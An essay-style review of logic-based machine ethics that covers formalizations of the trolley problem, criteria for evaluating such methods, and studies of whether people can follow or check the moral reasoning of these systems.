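# Evaluating formal logic-based methods for machine ethics

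## What logic-based machine ethics is and why it is hard to judge

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act or advise. Computer scientists and moral philosophers both work in the field, and their work ranges from essays to robots. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) counted 48 systems that someone had built or described in enough detail to build. Logic-based machine ethics is one branch of the field. Its practitioners state a situation and a moral principle in a formal language, and a program then uses explicit rules of inference to derive whether an action or a whole plan is permissible, impermissible or obligatory. The main alternative is to train a system on examples of human moral judgment and let it generalize.

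In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), the philosopher James Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have moral consequences, intended or not, such as the robot camel jockeys in Qatar that reduced the need for slave boys as riders. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process moral information about a variety of situations and work out what to do in them. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and normal adult humans are the standard example.

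Researchers who use logic are trying to build explicit ethical agents. An explicit agent's program represents a moral principle and reasons from it, whereas the cash machine's program contains no statement about honesty. Moor says that an explicit agent acts from ethics and not merely according to it. He concedes that the line between implicit and explicit may be a matter of degree, and Tolmeijer and colleagues object that he never defines an agent, so it is unclear whether an autopilot is one. This trouble seldom arises with logic-based methods, because one can usually point to the formula that states the principle.

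### The parts of a method

A logic-based method has five parts:

- a description of the situation, which records the facts and sometimes the agent's beliefs about them;
- causal laws, which connect each action with its effects;
- moral valuations, which mark facts or actions as good, bad or neutral, often with a number;
- a moral principle, the rule that settles permissibility, such as "choose the best outcome" or "never use harm as a means";
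- an inference engine, usually a general-purpose theorem prover or solver, which derives the verdict from the other four.

Different systems rely on these parts to different degrees. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, builds a logic around Kant's rule that one should act only on a maxim that one can will as a universal law. He writes causal laws as explicit formulas. In one, making a false promise to repay money causes the promiser to have money for travel. He uses almost no moral valuations, because he wants the verdict to come from Kant's rule and non-moral background knowledge, without a list of forbidden acts.

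*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) includes more in its description of the situation. Its example is Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner, Pablo, lies to his interrogators about where his comrade is hiding. He names the cemetery, believing this is false, but the comrade happens to be there and dies. The formal description therefore separates what Pablo believes from what is true. A principle based on expected outcomes permits the lie, while one based on actual outcomes forbids it, even though both are applied to the same facts and neither involves a logical error.

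Most principles in the literature come from three traditions of moral philosophy. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, and utilitarians, the best-known among them, want the greatest total well-being. Deontologists judge an action by the duties and principles that apply to it, whatever the result. Virtue ethicists start from character and ask what a just or courageous person would do.

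### Families of formalism

Deontic logic adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition to ordinary logic. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi think it suits law-like codes but not theories that judge actions by their consequences (*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, 2020). That seems too strong, since they also describe a robot-ethics project that used the philosopher John Horty's utilitarian version of deontic logic.

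Answer set programming is a style of logic programming that allows rules to have exceptions. For example, a programmer can write that a lie is impermissible unless there is reason to think the listener is a murderer, and the lie stays impermissible until such a reason is found. The solver returns answer sets, each a consistent set of conclusions. Icard and colleagues use this approach.

Planning formalisms describe the world by variables, and actions by their preconditions and effects, so one can judge a sequence of actions as a whole. Model checking suits the same kind of description. A program examines every reachable state of a system model to see whether a stated property holds. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Dennis and colleagues used formal verification to establish that an autonomous agent selects the most ethical plan available under a specified policy.

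Higher-order logic is expressive enough to define other logics inside it. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) embeds deontic logics and ethical theories in higher-order logic, using Isabelle/HOL. Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules of its logic. The paper's framework, LogiKEy, lets a researcher change the logic, the theory or the example and run the same provers again.

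The families overlap in practice. For example, Ghosh and Smith classify actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and then apply model checking to the result.

### The trolley cases as planning tasks

The running example is two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Many people accept throwing the switch but object strongly to pushing the man.

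In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) write both cases as planning tasks. A planning task consists of variables, actions, an initial state and a goal. Some actions are the agent's own, and others are timed events, which happen by themselves at fixed moments if their conditions hold.

The switch case has four variables. *Man* and *men* record whether the one person and the five are alive or dead, *tram* records whether the trolley is at the start, on the left track or on the right track, and *lever* records whether the lever points left or right. At first everyone is alive, the trolley is at the start and the lever points right, towards the five. The agent has one action, *pull*, which flips the lever. The event *advance* occurs at times 1 and 2. At time 1 the trolley moves onto the track the lever selects, and at time 2 it kills whoever is there.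 The goal is for the five to live, so the agent must pull at time 0.

The footbridge case needs only two variables. *Man* is on the bridge or dead on the track, and *men*, which represents the five, is alive or dead. The action *push* is possible only if the man is on the bridge, and it leaves him dead on the track. At time 1, *advance* kills the five if the man is still on the bridge.

Next come the valuations. The survival of the five is worth +5 and their death −5; for the one person the figures are +1 and −1. The value of a final state *s* is the sum of the values of all facts that hold in it:

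u(*s*) = Σ u(*f*), over every fact *f* true in *s*.

The positions of the lever and the trolley are worth zero, which leaves two terms in each sum.

| | Five people | One person | Final sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch, pull | +5 | −1 | 4 |
| Switch, do nothing | −5 | +1 | −4 |
| Footbridge, push | +5 | −1 | 4 |
| Footbridge, do nothing | −5 | +1 | −4 |

Lindner and colleagues also give the act of pushing a value of its own, −1, because they take pushing to be bad in itself. Pulling gets zero. The −1 does not enter the sum, which covers facts in the final state and leaves actions out. (If it did, the push would come to 3, still far above −4.)

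So the sums are the same in both cases. The difference lies in the value of the act and in the causal laws. In the switch case, the pull would save the five even if the man on the sidetrack survived, whereas in the footbridge case the man's fall stops the trolley. A utilitarian principle doesn't take these differences into account and permits both acts. The principle of double effect, which allows harm as a side effect of a good aim but not as a means to it, permits only the pull.

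### Judging a method and judging its verdicts

An obvious way to test a moral machine is to compare its verdicts with those of a competent human. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a proposed "ethical Turing test" in which the machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's.

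Matching the expected verdict on the switch case establishes very little about a program. A utilitarian program permits pulling the switch because that has a utility of 4, compared with −4 for not pulling it. A double-effect program permits it because the one death is not what saves the five. A program with a single stored line, "pull: permissible", gives the same output without any reasoning. Adding the footbridge case separates utilitarianism from double effect, but a lookup table with a second stored line would pass that test too.

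A mismatch is no easier to interpret. Suppose a program permits the push and the ethicist does not. If the programmer meant to implement utilitarianism, the program is working correctly and the ethicist disagrees with utilitarianism. If the programmer meant to implement something else, the fault may lie in any of the five parts, including choices that look harmless. For example, Lindner and colleagues chose to score survival as well as death. If they had scored only the deaths and left survival at zero, utilitarianism would still favor pulling over doing nothing, by −1 to −5. But their version of double effect requires a final sum above zero, so it would now forbid pulling.

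Moor argued that because ethical standards are fuzzy enough to allow disagreement, the most convincing evidence of a robot's competence would probably be the justifications it could offer for its decisions. He added that competence does not settle whether to use the machine. For example, a woman could justifiably want to choose her next meal herself even if a robot were quite able to choose it for her.

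Researchers who evaluate language models have run into the same problem. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticize existing tests for focusing on verdict prediction at the expense of moral reasoning. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up a distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for appropriate reasons. The concern is that a language model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. This is much less of a concern for logic-based methods, because the derivation produces the verdict. The greater concern with these methods is that people write the formulas by hand and may misstate the facts or the theory.

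Language models have also changed the case for logic-based methods. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) recalls that, until recently, many people believed a machine with moral understanding would need either a moral theory written in a symbolic programming language or some way of learning values from people. The same paper reports that when frontier models wrote rubrics for the moral analysis of cases, they captured 83 to 89 percent of the considerations in human-written rubrics. Sensible verdicts are therefore no longer scarce, and logic-based methods need another justification. The most plausible one is that people can inspect and check the reasoning.

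### What the field measures, and what it should

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Computational Machine Ethics*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and found no standard metric and no generally accepted method of evaluation. Many researchers make up their own criteria. Nearly half of the papers that start from a theory or a set of rules, which include logic-based work, contained no evaluation, while most papers on systems that learn from examples did contain one. The survey is not exhaustive, so these proportions are approximate. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the main reason for the missing evaluations is unfinished implementations, which are hard to test. Some papers walk the reader through a dilemma instead, but Zhong and colleagues do not count that as evaluation, which seems right.

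They sort existing evaluations by criterion and by technique. The three criteria are normative ethical performance (agreement with the principles the designers adopted), descriptive ethical performance (agreement with human judgments), and computational efficiency (such as running time). The techniques are empirical methods, such as trials with robots or simulations, and formal methods, such as model checking and mathematical proof. They list work with no evaluation under a separate heading.

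One robot controller has been both tested in robot trials and formally verified. Winfield and colleagues ran a small robot that had to keep a stand-in for a human out of a virtual hole. Dennis and colleagues then model-checked the controller's decision component in similar scenarios. They proved, among other properties, that the component selects an action predicted to end with the human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to end the same way. The trials provide evidence of how the whole robot behaves in a few situations. The proof covers every run of the model, but it depends on the quality of the specification and does not rule out faults in the robot's lower-level control.

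These headings include no measure of whether a person can follow the reasoning. This is odd, since Zhong and colleagues say logic-based approaches are renowned for their transparency. Efficiency is the easiest criterion to compare across systems, but they acknowledge that it does not measure ethical merit. Judging whether a system agrees with its adopted principles requires knowing which principles it embodies, and this can be difficult to determine. When two philosophers and a computer scientist classified systems by ethical theory for Tolmeijer and colleagues, they still could not agree on four papers after several rounds.

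Similar doubts appear in work on learning agents that act on explicit reasons. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) treats numerical metrics as useful for diagnosis but insufficient for judging such an agent. According to the paper, evaluators must also ask whether the agent's behaviour fits sound normative reasoning and whether its theory captures what matters morally in its surroundings. The paper does not settle which criteria to use or who is entitled to judge.

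The five parts of a method suggest a more useful set of criteria. Two of these criteria concern the derivation. *Comprehensibility* is how well a person can understand the system's reasoning and predict further verdicts from it. *Checkability* is how far a person or an independent program can confirm that a verdict follows from the stated premises. A derivation can do well on both and still start from false premises, so evaluators also need to ask whether the description, the causal laws and the valuations match the situation.

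Two more criteria concern the moral principle. *Neutrality* is a formalism's ability to express rival ethical theories without favouring one. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a formalization keeps a theory's reasons as well as its verdicts. The program that stores "pull: permissible" has no faithfulness because it records a verdict without any reasons.

The inference engine introduces the issue of *computational complexity*, which is how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. This complexity depends heavily on the choice of principle. A program can confirm that a plan contains no intrinsically bad action by reading through the plan once, but it may have to search through an enormous number of alternatives to confirm that no better outcome was possible.

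## Whether people can follow the reasoning

If the case for logic-based methods is that people can inspect the reasoning, it depends largely on whether they understand it. Few researchers have checked whether they do. A 2018 review by Adadi and Berrada, cited in *Personalized explanation in machine learning* (2019), found that only 5 percent of papers on explaining AI systems dealt with evaluating the explanations.

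### Transparency, explainability, fidelity and comprehensibility

A method is transparent if people can inspect its rules, and explainable if the system gives reasons for its verdicts. Those reasons have fidelity if they are the ones that produced the verdict. Comprehensibility also requires that a person be able to predict further verdicts from the rules or the reasons.

A method can have some of these properties without the others. Publishing a program of ten thousand rules makes it transparent, but hardly anyone could predict its next verdict. Suppose, too, that a programmer gives a double-effect program an explanation module that always prints "because more people survive". In the switch case, this explanation is clear and true. But anyone who relies on it will expect the program to permit pushing the man off the footbridge, which the program forbids.

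*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats intelligibility and fidelity as independent criteria. (It calls fidelity "faithfulness", which is different from the faithfulness of a formalization to a moral theory.) But Dyoub and colleagues say in a footnote that they use explainability, interpretability and comprehensibility interchangeably, which makes it easy to offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

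In *Building Bridges for Better Machines*, the philosopher Timo Speith (2023) judges explanations by comprehensibility, fidelity and assessability. On his account, a faithful explanation can omit or simplify details but cannot contain anything false. An explanation is assessable if it lets someone judge whether the system has a particular property they care about, such as fairness or safety. In one of his examples, two hiring systems both rank an applicant last, one because she is the least qualified and the other because she is Black and a woman. A clear and accurate account of how the software sorts its list would not help anyone tell the two systems apart.

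Transparency also comes in degrees. In *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) borrow a distinction between decomposability (transparency of a system's parts) and simulatability (transparency of the whole). They set simulatability aside because they think complete decomposability includes it. This seems wrong, because a beginner at chess can know how every piece moves and still have no idea what will happen in the game. Comprehensibility, as defined here, is closer to simulatability, which is harder to achieve than decomposability.

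### The claim that logic rules are easy to understand

Dyoub and colleagues state that humans easily comprehend logic rules. They don't set out the argument in one place, but it rests on four premises:

1. Ethicists have always stated their theories and dilemmas declaratively, and have used formal and informal logic to reason about them.
2. Ethical rules tolerate exceptions, and there are logics that handle exceptions much as common sense does.
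3. A logic rule shows its conclusion next to its conditions, so a reader can see why the conclusion holds.
4. In an experiment, people correctly applied a rule that a logic-based program had learned, although they could not find the rule themselves from the same data.

The habits of ethicists are weak evidence that people can follow the reasoning, since the people who most need to understand a care robot are patients and nurses. Coping with exceptions in daily life, as everyone does, doesn't guarantee being able to read a notation for them. Showing the conditions next to the conclusion is a form of transparency, but Dyoub and colleagues also write that the conditions cause the conclusion, which confuses inference with causation. For example, a program may infer a fire from smoke even though the smoke did not cause the fire.

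The experiment, which Stephen Muggleton and colleagues published in 2018, concerned inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning whose output is a set of logic rules. The researchers wanted to meet a demanding standard that Donald Michie had proposed in 1988, that a learning program should be able to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the data alone. The experiment is good evidence of comprehension because the participants had to use the rule. But Muggleton and Schmid (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, describe that earlier work as covering simple classification tasks. In their own trials, people understood more when the concepts were taught in order of increasing complexity.

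A program's structure may also affect how easily people understand it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes a 2017 user study in which participants saw differently structured definitions of relations such as "grandfather" and "ancestor" and answered timed questions about a family tree. The results partly confirmed that programs are easier to understand when their structure makes them shorter. Encouraging participants to think of meaningful names for the intermediate concepts did not measurably help.

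So whether people understand a logic program seems to depend on the program itself, how it is arranged and the order in which they see its parts. None of these experiments used moral rules.

### Short rules and long derivations

A single rule with an exception is a fair test of the claim at its strongest. In answer set programming, the earlier rule about lying to a murderer could look like this:

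impermissible(X) ← lie(X), *not* murderer_listening(X)

Most readers will understand the general meaning immediately, but they may misjudge a lie to a stranger about whom the program has no information. The program classifies that lie as impermissible because *not* means only that it cannot derive the exception. A reader who takes *not* to mean "it is known to be false that" would expect no verdict without more information. One sentence of instruction prevents this mistake, so the claim is well supported for a rule of this size.

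The reasoning is harder to follow when there are several rules. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, give three rules for a self-driving car. The car is normally permitted to drive through an intersection if the light is green. It is obliged to stop if pedestrians are crossing. It is not permitted to drive through if there is a stop sign and it has not stopped. Each rule is easy to read. When the light is green and pedestrians are crossing, readers will assume that the car must stop and may not drive through. As written, though, the rules both oblige the car to stop and permit it to drive through, because no rule makes the obligation cancel the permission.

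Readers could also misunderstand "not permitted" in the same system, because the program can still take an action with that label. Breaking a rule adds penalty points, and the solver looks for a plan that avoids them. Merhout and Inclezan apply this to a hospital's nurse schedule with twenty policies. Understaffing a shift is "not permitted" and adds 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, while ignoring one nurse's preference adds 3. A solver that minimizes the total would therefore leave a shift one nurse short (6 points) rather than ignore three preferences (9 points), although someone who had read only the English version of the policies would predict the opposite.

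Longer derivations are even harder to follow, as researchers who favor logic admit. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) discuss agents that reason by explicit rules about their beliefs, goals and intentions. They concede that the derivations "can be complex to follow", but add that the design mimics an account of human reasoning. That helps a reader understand single steps, but not keep two hundred of them in mind. Machine-checked proofs present much the same problem, since people need a different sort of explanation from the proof that a theorem prover produces.

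Speith makes a similar concession about his own system, in which a robot reaches decisions by building a graph of arguments. He thinks the graphs are too complex for laypeople, and that perhaps only an expert, if anyone, could follow the reasoning in them. He proposes translating the graph for each audience. After a resuscitation, the robot would give the doctor a status code and the number of the regulation that applied. It would tell the patient that it had tried to revive him because he had a heart attack.

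This kind of translation loses some fidelity. Speith defends the loss by comparing it to Galileo's law of falling bodies, which is false but accurate enough near the Earth's surface, and which schools still teach. The comparison is helpful, but physicists know where Galileo's law breaks down and by how much, while nobody has a comparable estimate for a simplified moral explanation. Speith leaves the details of the translation to future research.

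### Extracting reasons from a verdict

Finding the parts of the formula that determined the verdict can shorten an explanation without making anything up. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney, 2019) does this for HERA, a software library for moral reasoning. Its example is a symmetric trolley case with one person on each track. Person 2 dies if the bystander pulls the lever, and person 1 dies otherwise.

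Under the "do no harm" principle, an action is permissible if it causes nothing bad. In HERA, an action causes a consequence if both occur and the consequence would not have occurred without the action. Refraining never appears in the causal laws, so it never causes anything, and the program classifies it as permissible. To explain why, the program could print the whole formula, which checks for each person's death and each person's survival whether it is bad and whether refraining caused it. That is already eight items for two people, and it would be twenty-four if the model represented six people separately.

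Write *d*₁ for the death of person 1 and ¬*d*₂ for the survival of person 2. The extraction then goes as follows.

1. Only things that happened can have a cause, and what happened is *d*₁ and ¬*d*₂. So the formula comes down to two conditions, both of which must hold:

   (*d*₁ is not bad **or** not caused) **and** (¬*d*₂ is not bad **or** not caused).

2. The program looks for *prime implicants*. A prime implicant is a set of statements that together guarantee the formula, with none to spare. Here one takes one statement from each bracket, which gives four sets.

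3. It discards the sets that are false in this situation. Person 1's death is bad, so the two sets containing "*d*₁ is not bad" drop out. The two that remain are the *sufficient reasons*. One is that refraining caused neither the death of person 1 nor the survival of person 2. The other is that it did not cause the death, and the survival is not bad.

4. The program looks for *prime implicates*. A prime implicate is an either-or statement that must be true if the formula is true, again with no part to spare. Here these are the two brackets themselves. If either were false, refraining would be impermissible, so they are the *necessary reasons*. Since the death is in fact bad, the first bracket shrinks to "*d*₁ is not caused".

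5. Finally, the program looks for a necessary reason that is wholly contained in a sufficient one. "*d*₁ is not caused" qualifies. The second bracket doesn't, because no sufficient reason contains both of its halves.

The result is a short explanation that refraining is permissible because it does not cause the death of person 1. For an impermissible action, the program negates the formula and repeats the procedure. For the pull, this yields the facts that person 2's death is bad and that the pull causes it.

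Lindner and Möllney expect sufficient reasons to show the regularity behind a verdict, and necessary reasons to show what would have had to be different for the verdict to change. Both kinds of reason have high fidelity because they come from the same formula that produced the verdict.

The short sentence is not always available, however. Suppose that pulling the lever kills two people. Either death alone is enough to make the pull impermissible, so neither is necessary. It is necessary only that the pull causes one death or the other, and no sufficient reason contains that statement. The program then has to use one of the longer kinds of reason. This limitation matters because accidents with several victims are common.

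Another limitation is that the listener may not know the principle. A listener who is told that pulling causes a death might ask why that settles the matter, and Lindner and Möllney leave open how the program should answer. They also borrow the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of visiting a friend in hospital. "I am visiting you because visiting is not bad" is a correct reason under one of HERA's principles, but the friend would want to hear something about care.

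### Why this plan and not that one

People who ask for an explanation often have an alternative in mind, so someone who asks "Why did you refrain?" usually means "Why did you refrain instead of pulling the lever?" A contrastive explanation answers the longer question. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic et al., 2020) gives the example of a care robot that can get an elderly man, Frank, to exercise either by begging him or by lying that it will be decommissioned if he stays unhealthy. Under a principle that forbids intrinsically bad actions, the system's explanation is that the plan with the lie is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, whereas the other plan is permissible because begging him is not.

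*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) shows how the system gets a second plan to compare with the first. In its version of the switch case, a railway conductor uses a planner that follows the do-no-harm principle. The planner recommends not pulling the lever, and five people will die. The conductor asks why it did not recommend pulling the lever. The system then looks for a plan that includes the pull and satisfies do-no-harm, but there is none, because every plan with the pull causes a death. So it drops the moral constraint and plans again with the pull still required. It then extracts the necessary reasons for both plans and presents them side by side. Refraining is permissible because the conductor's action does not cause the five deaths, and pulling is impermissible because his action causes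 the one death.

The conductor can repeat the question under another principle, such as utilitarianism. The system then replies that refraining is permissible under do-no-harm, while pulling is permissible under utilitarianism because five saved lives are better than one. Both statements are true, but the comparison changes the action and the principle at the same time, and it omits that utilitarianism forbids refraining. The conductor could easily conclude that both options are acceptable under either principle.

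Merhout and Inclezan build contrastive explanations for the nurse schedule in a similar way. The user asks, for example, why Zelda has 3 February off. The program forbids that day off, solves the schedule again and reports which policies the new schedule breaks. In this case, the new schedule breaks Zelda's wish to have her first day off on a Saturday.

Their other example shows how an explanation can misrepresent what the solver found. The user asks why Howard is not on the day shift on 8 February. The solver gets stuck in a very large search, so the program stops it after five seconds and uses the latest schedule it found. In that schedule, another nurse, Yanni, loses her preferred shift. The explanation then states that if Howard had worked the day shift, "all possible schedules would violate policies". The solver did not establish this, because it was stopped before it had ruled out a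 schedule that violates no policy. A note at the end mentions that other schedules might violate different policies, but not that one might violate none.

### What people understood in experiments

The most direct test of whether people can read logical rules comes from Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*. Their robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. It has a rule to leave the store with as many items as possible and a stronger rule against shoplifting, so it buys the glasses and leaves the watch. In temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (**G**) to ordinary logic, the rule against shoplifting is

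**G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*)), for every object *o*.

The system translates this as "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought".

Eighty-nine people read five short dialogues with the robot, in one of three versions. The first version used the full system. The second kept the same content but inserted the rules almost literally, in phrases such as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". In the third, the robot gave only vague answers, such as "the alternative would have broken more important rules". After each dialogue, participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, that they understood how it makes decisions, and that they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way.

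| Rating | Test result | Share of variance (partial η²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understands what the robot communicates | F(2,86) = 14.26, p < .001 | .25 |
| Understands how it decides | F(2,86) = 16.82, p < .001 | .28 |
| Trusts it to obey norms | F(2,86) = 5.70, p = .005 | .12 |

F measures how much the three groups differ relative to how much people within each group differ, and values this large would rarely arise by chance. The full system scored higher than the other two versions on both ratings of understanding. On trust, it scored clearly higher than the version with near-literal rules, but not than the other version.

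Kasenberg and colleagues found no significant difference between the two weaker versions on any rating. People who saw the robot's actual rules in near-literal form did not feel that they understood the robot better than people who got evasive answers. This is evidence against the view that logic rules are easy to understand as they stand. Translating the rules into good English did help, but the system can translate only a small fragment of its logic, and Kasenberg and colleagues doubt that every formula in that logic has a coherent English equivalent.

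All three ratings, however, record what people believed about their own understanding. Kasenberg and colleagues call the second a "mental model", but no participant had to use that model for anything. *Personalized explanation in machine learning* distinguishes objective measures of whether an explanation helps someone perform a task from subjective measures of whether the person accepts it. Subjective measures are easy to collect and remain popular. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations for charts that did not involve ethics or logic, 128 participants rated their understanding at 3.96 out of 5 with explanations and 3.61 without.

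Merhout and Inclezan also relied on it when they showed their two nurse-schedule explanations to 12 people. Nine said the explanation about Zelda made sense on first reading, and nine said the same of the one about Howard. Nobody said the Howard explanation made no sense, although it claimed more than the solver had found. Five people wanted more information about it, and one asked for all the reasons in place of the closing note. With 12 participants the percentages mean little, but the example shows why a feeling of understanding is a poor guide, since an explanation can claim too much and still make sense to readers.

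Krarup, Lindner and colleagues came closer to testing comprehension by asking people to predict a verdict. They recruited 300 participants online and analysed 245, excluding those who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. Each participant read a robot's judgment of the switch case together with an explanation. The six versions, each read by 37 to 44 people, used one of three principles (deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm), with or without a contrast to the other option. The deontological robot, for example, judged that the man can pull the lever because pulling a lever is not inherently bad. Participants then read the footbridge case and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four judgments: that pushing is ethical, that refraining is ethical, that both are, or that neither is.

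The ratings depended strongly on which principle the explanation used (F(6,944) = 33.452, p < .0001). People who read a utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely to approve of the push, while those who read an explanation based on one of the other two principles thought it was more likely to approve of refraining. Contrastive explanations tended to have a larger effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may supply the contrast themselves, or that the shorter explanation already contained enough information.

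They conclude that the explanations taught participants how the robot reasons about moral questions. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, as we can see by listing the verdicts the three principles give if we assume that pushing someone is inherently bad.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Refrain from pulling | Push the man | Refrain from pushing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deontology | permissible | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
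| Utilitarianism | permissible | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Do no harm | impermissible | permissible | impermissible | permissible |

Deontology and do-no-harm both imply that one should not push the man in the footbridge case, so the test could not show whether people had grasped the difference between them. Participants in those groups could also have given the right answer by reporting their own opinion, since this is the common intuition. Krarup and colleagues reply that the groups' ratings differed, so people cannot all have relied on their own views. That is correct, but the ratings would also have differed if only the utilitarian explanation had taught anyone anything. A group that received no explanation would have helped to settle this, but the study did not have one.

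The deontological explanation was also incomplete. Participants learned from it that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, but not whether pushing a man is. To predict the verdict, they had to guess the robot's moral valuations as well as its principle.

Finally, the study compared average ratings and did not count correct predictions. This matters because some explanations significantly changed what people expected of the robot but made those expectations less accurate in one respect. People who had read the do-no-harm explanation or the contrastive deontological explanation gave higher ratings than the utilitarian group to the judgment that neither option is ethical. Yet both principles permit refraining, and both contrastive explanations had told participants that refraining was permissible in the switch case.

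A better test would include a group without explanations, count correct answers, and use cases in which the robot's principle conflicts with most people's intuitions, such as when a do-no-harm robot lets five people die although it could pull a lever to save them. Krarup and colleagues note that they tried only a few simple principles on one dilemma, and that double effect or Kant's universal-law test might require an explanation of the principle itself.

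One can also ask people to find mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), 800 American crowd workers each read a step-by-step moral judgment by a model that interprets images and text, and said whether they found any error in the reasoning. They rated their agreement and their trust separately. The same design would suit a logical derivation with one faulty step, where the right answer is not in dispute. None of the studies of logic-based moral systems described here asked people to find such an error, or to follow a complete derivation or formal proof of a moral verdict.

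## Whether the reasoning can be checked

A program can check a method's reasoning even when no person could follow it. A proof assistant, for example, can confirm a proof of a million steps because it only has to compare each step with the rules of its logic.

An argument can also be easy to read but invalid. For example, someone might argue that using harm as a means is impermissible, that pulling the lever in the switch case does not use harm as a means, and that pulling the lever is therefore permissible. Many people accept both premises and the conclusion, but a proof assistant would reject the argument because the conclusion does not follow. Pulling the lever might be impermissible for another reason, such as doing more harm than good.

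Checking a moral machine means asking whether its verdict follows from the premises and whether it always acts on such verdicts. A robot could correctly derive that it must not push someone and then push him anyway, because of a bug in the code that turns verdicts into movements. Researchers have mostly used proof checking for the first question and model checking for the second, but the division isn't strict. *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties* describes how to turn an ethical rule into formal properties, so that proving that an agent's behaviour entails them also proves that the agent follows the rule.

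### Rival codes in a hospital

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) want robots to act only if there is a proof that the action is permissible under a code chosen by people. They prefer proofs to tests because a robot can pass every test and still fail in the next case.

Their example has two robots in an intensive care unit. R1's patient is on life support and expected to recover, but R1 could end the life support to obtain organs for five other people. R2's patient is in extreme pain and needs a very costly drug, which R2 could delay to save money. The best outcome is that neither robot takes these actions. The user uses a theorem prover to check whether this outcome follows from each of four ethical codes.

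| Code | What the robots ought to do | Does the best outcome follow? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J | R1 ought to end life support | No |
| J* | As J, and R2 ought to delay the drug | No |
| O | R2 ought not to delay the drug | No |
| O* | As O, and R1 ought not to end life support | Yes |

The proof for O* is short:

1. Under O*, R1 ought not to end life support. O* includes O, so R2 ought not to delay the drug.
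2. The robots do what they ought to do.
3. So life support continues and the drug arrives on time.
4. By a rule about outcomes, these two facts together make the outcome the best one.

The three negative answers mean two different things. Under J and J*, R1 ends the life support, which rules out the best outcome. O places no obligation on R1, so the best outcome may or may not happen. Bringsjord and colleagues write that the best outcome can be obtained only under O*, but the queries support a weaker claim, that only O* guarantees it.

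The second step of the proof is an assumption that, strictly speaking, applies only to what the paper calls stringent obligations, which a robot ought to make sure that it has. The proof also assumes that the obligations in the example are stringent. The example therefore answers the first question about checking but only assumes an answer to the second.

Readers can check the result independently by translating the codes into first-order logic and running any standard prover. Bringsjord and colleagues also want people to be able to follow the proofs, so they recommend natural deduction, in which one makes a supposition and derives its consequences, much as mathematicians do. Many automatic provers use resolution instead. A program can check either kind of proof, but the researchers call resolution proofs "generally impenetrable" to human beings.

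### Proofs and counterexamples in LogiKEy

LogiKEy, the framework of Benzmüller and colleagues, makes it easier to experiment with codes like these. It has three layers: a logic, an ethical or legal theory written in that logic, and an application. The logic layer defines moral terms inside higher-order logic. In standard deontic logic, for example, something ought to be so if it is so in every ideal alternative to the present situation. With ○ for "it ought to be that", the definition is

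○φ = λ*w*. ∀*v* (*R w v* → φ *v*).

Here λ*w* marks a function of the situation *w*, and *R w v* means that *v* is an ideal alternative to *w*. With this definition, existing provers for higher-order logic can reason about obligations, so nobody has to write a special prover.

After stating a conjecture in Isabelle/HOL, the user can test it with two tools. Sledgehammer passes the conjecture to several automatic provers, and if one finds a proof, Isabelle reconstructs it using its own rules. Nitpick looks for a counterexample, a small model in which the premises are true and the conjecture is false. Because higher-order logic is undecidable, sometimes neither tool gives an answer, but Benzmüller and colleagues report that this often is not a problem.

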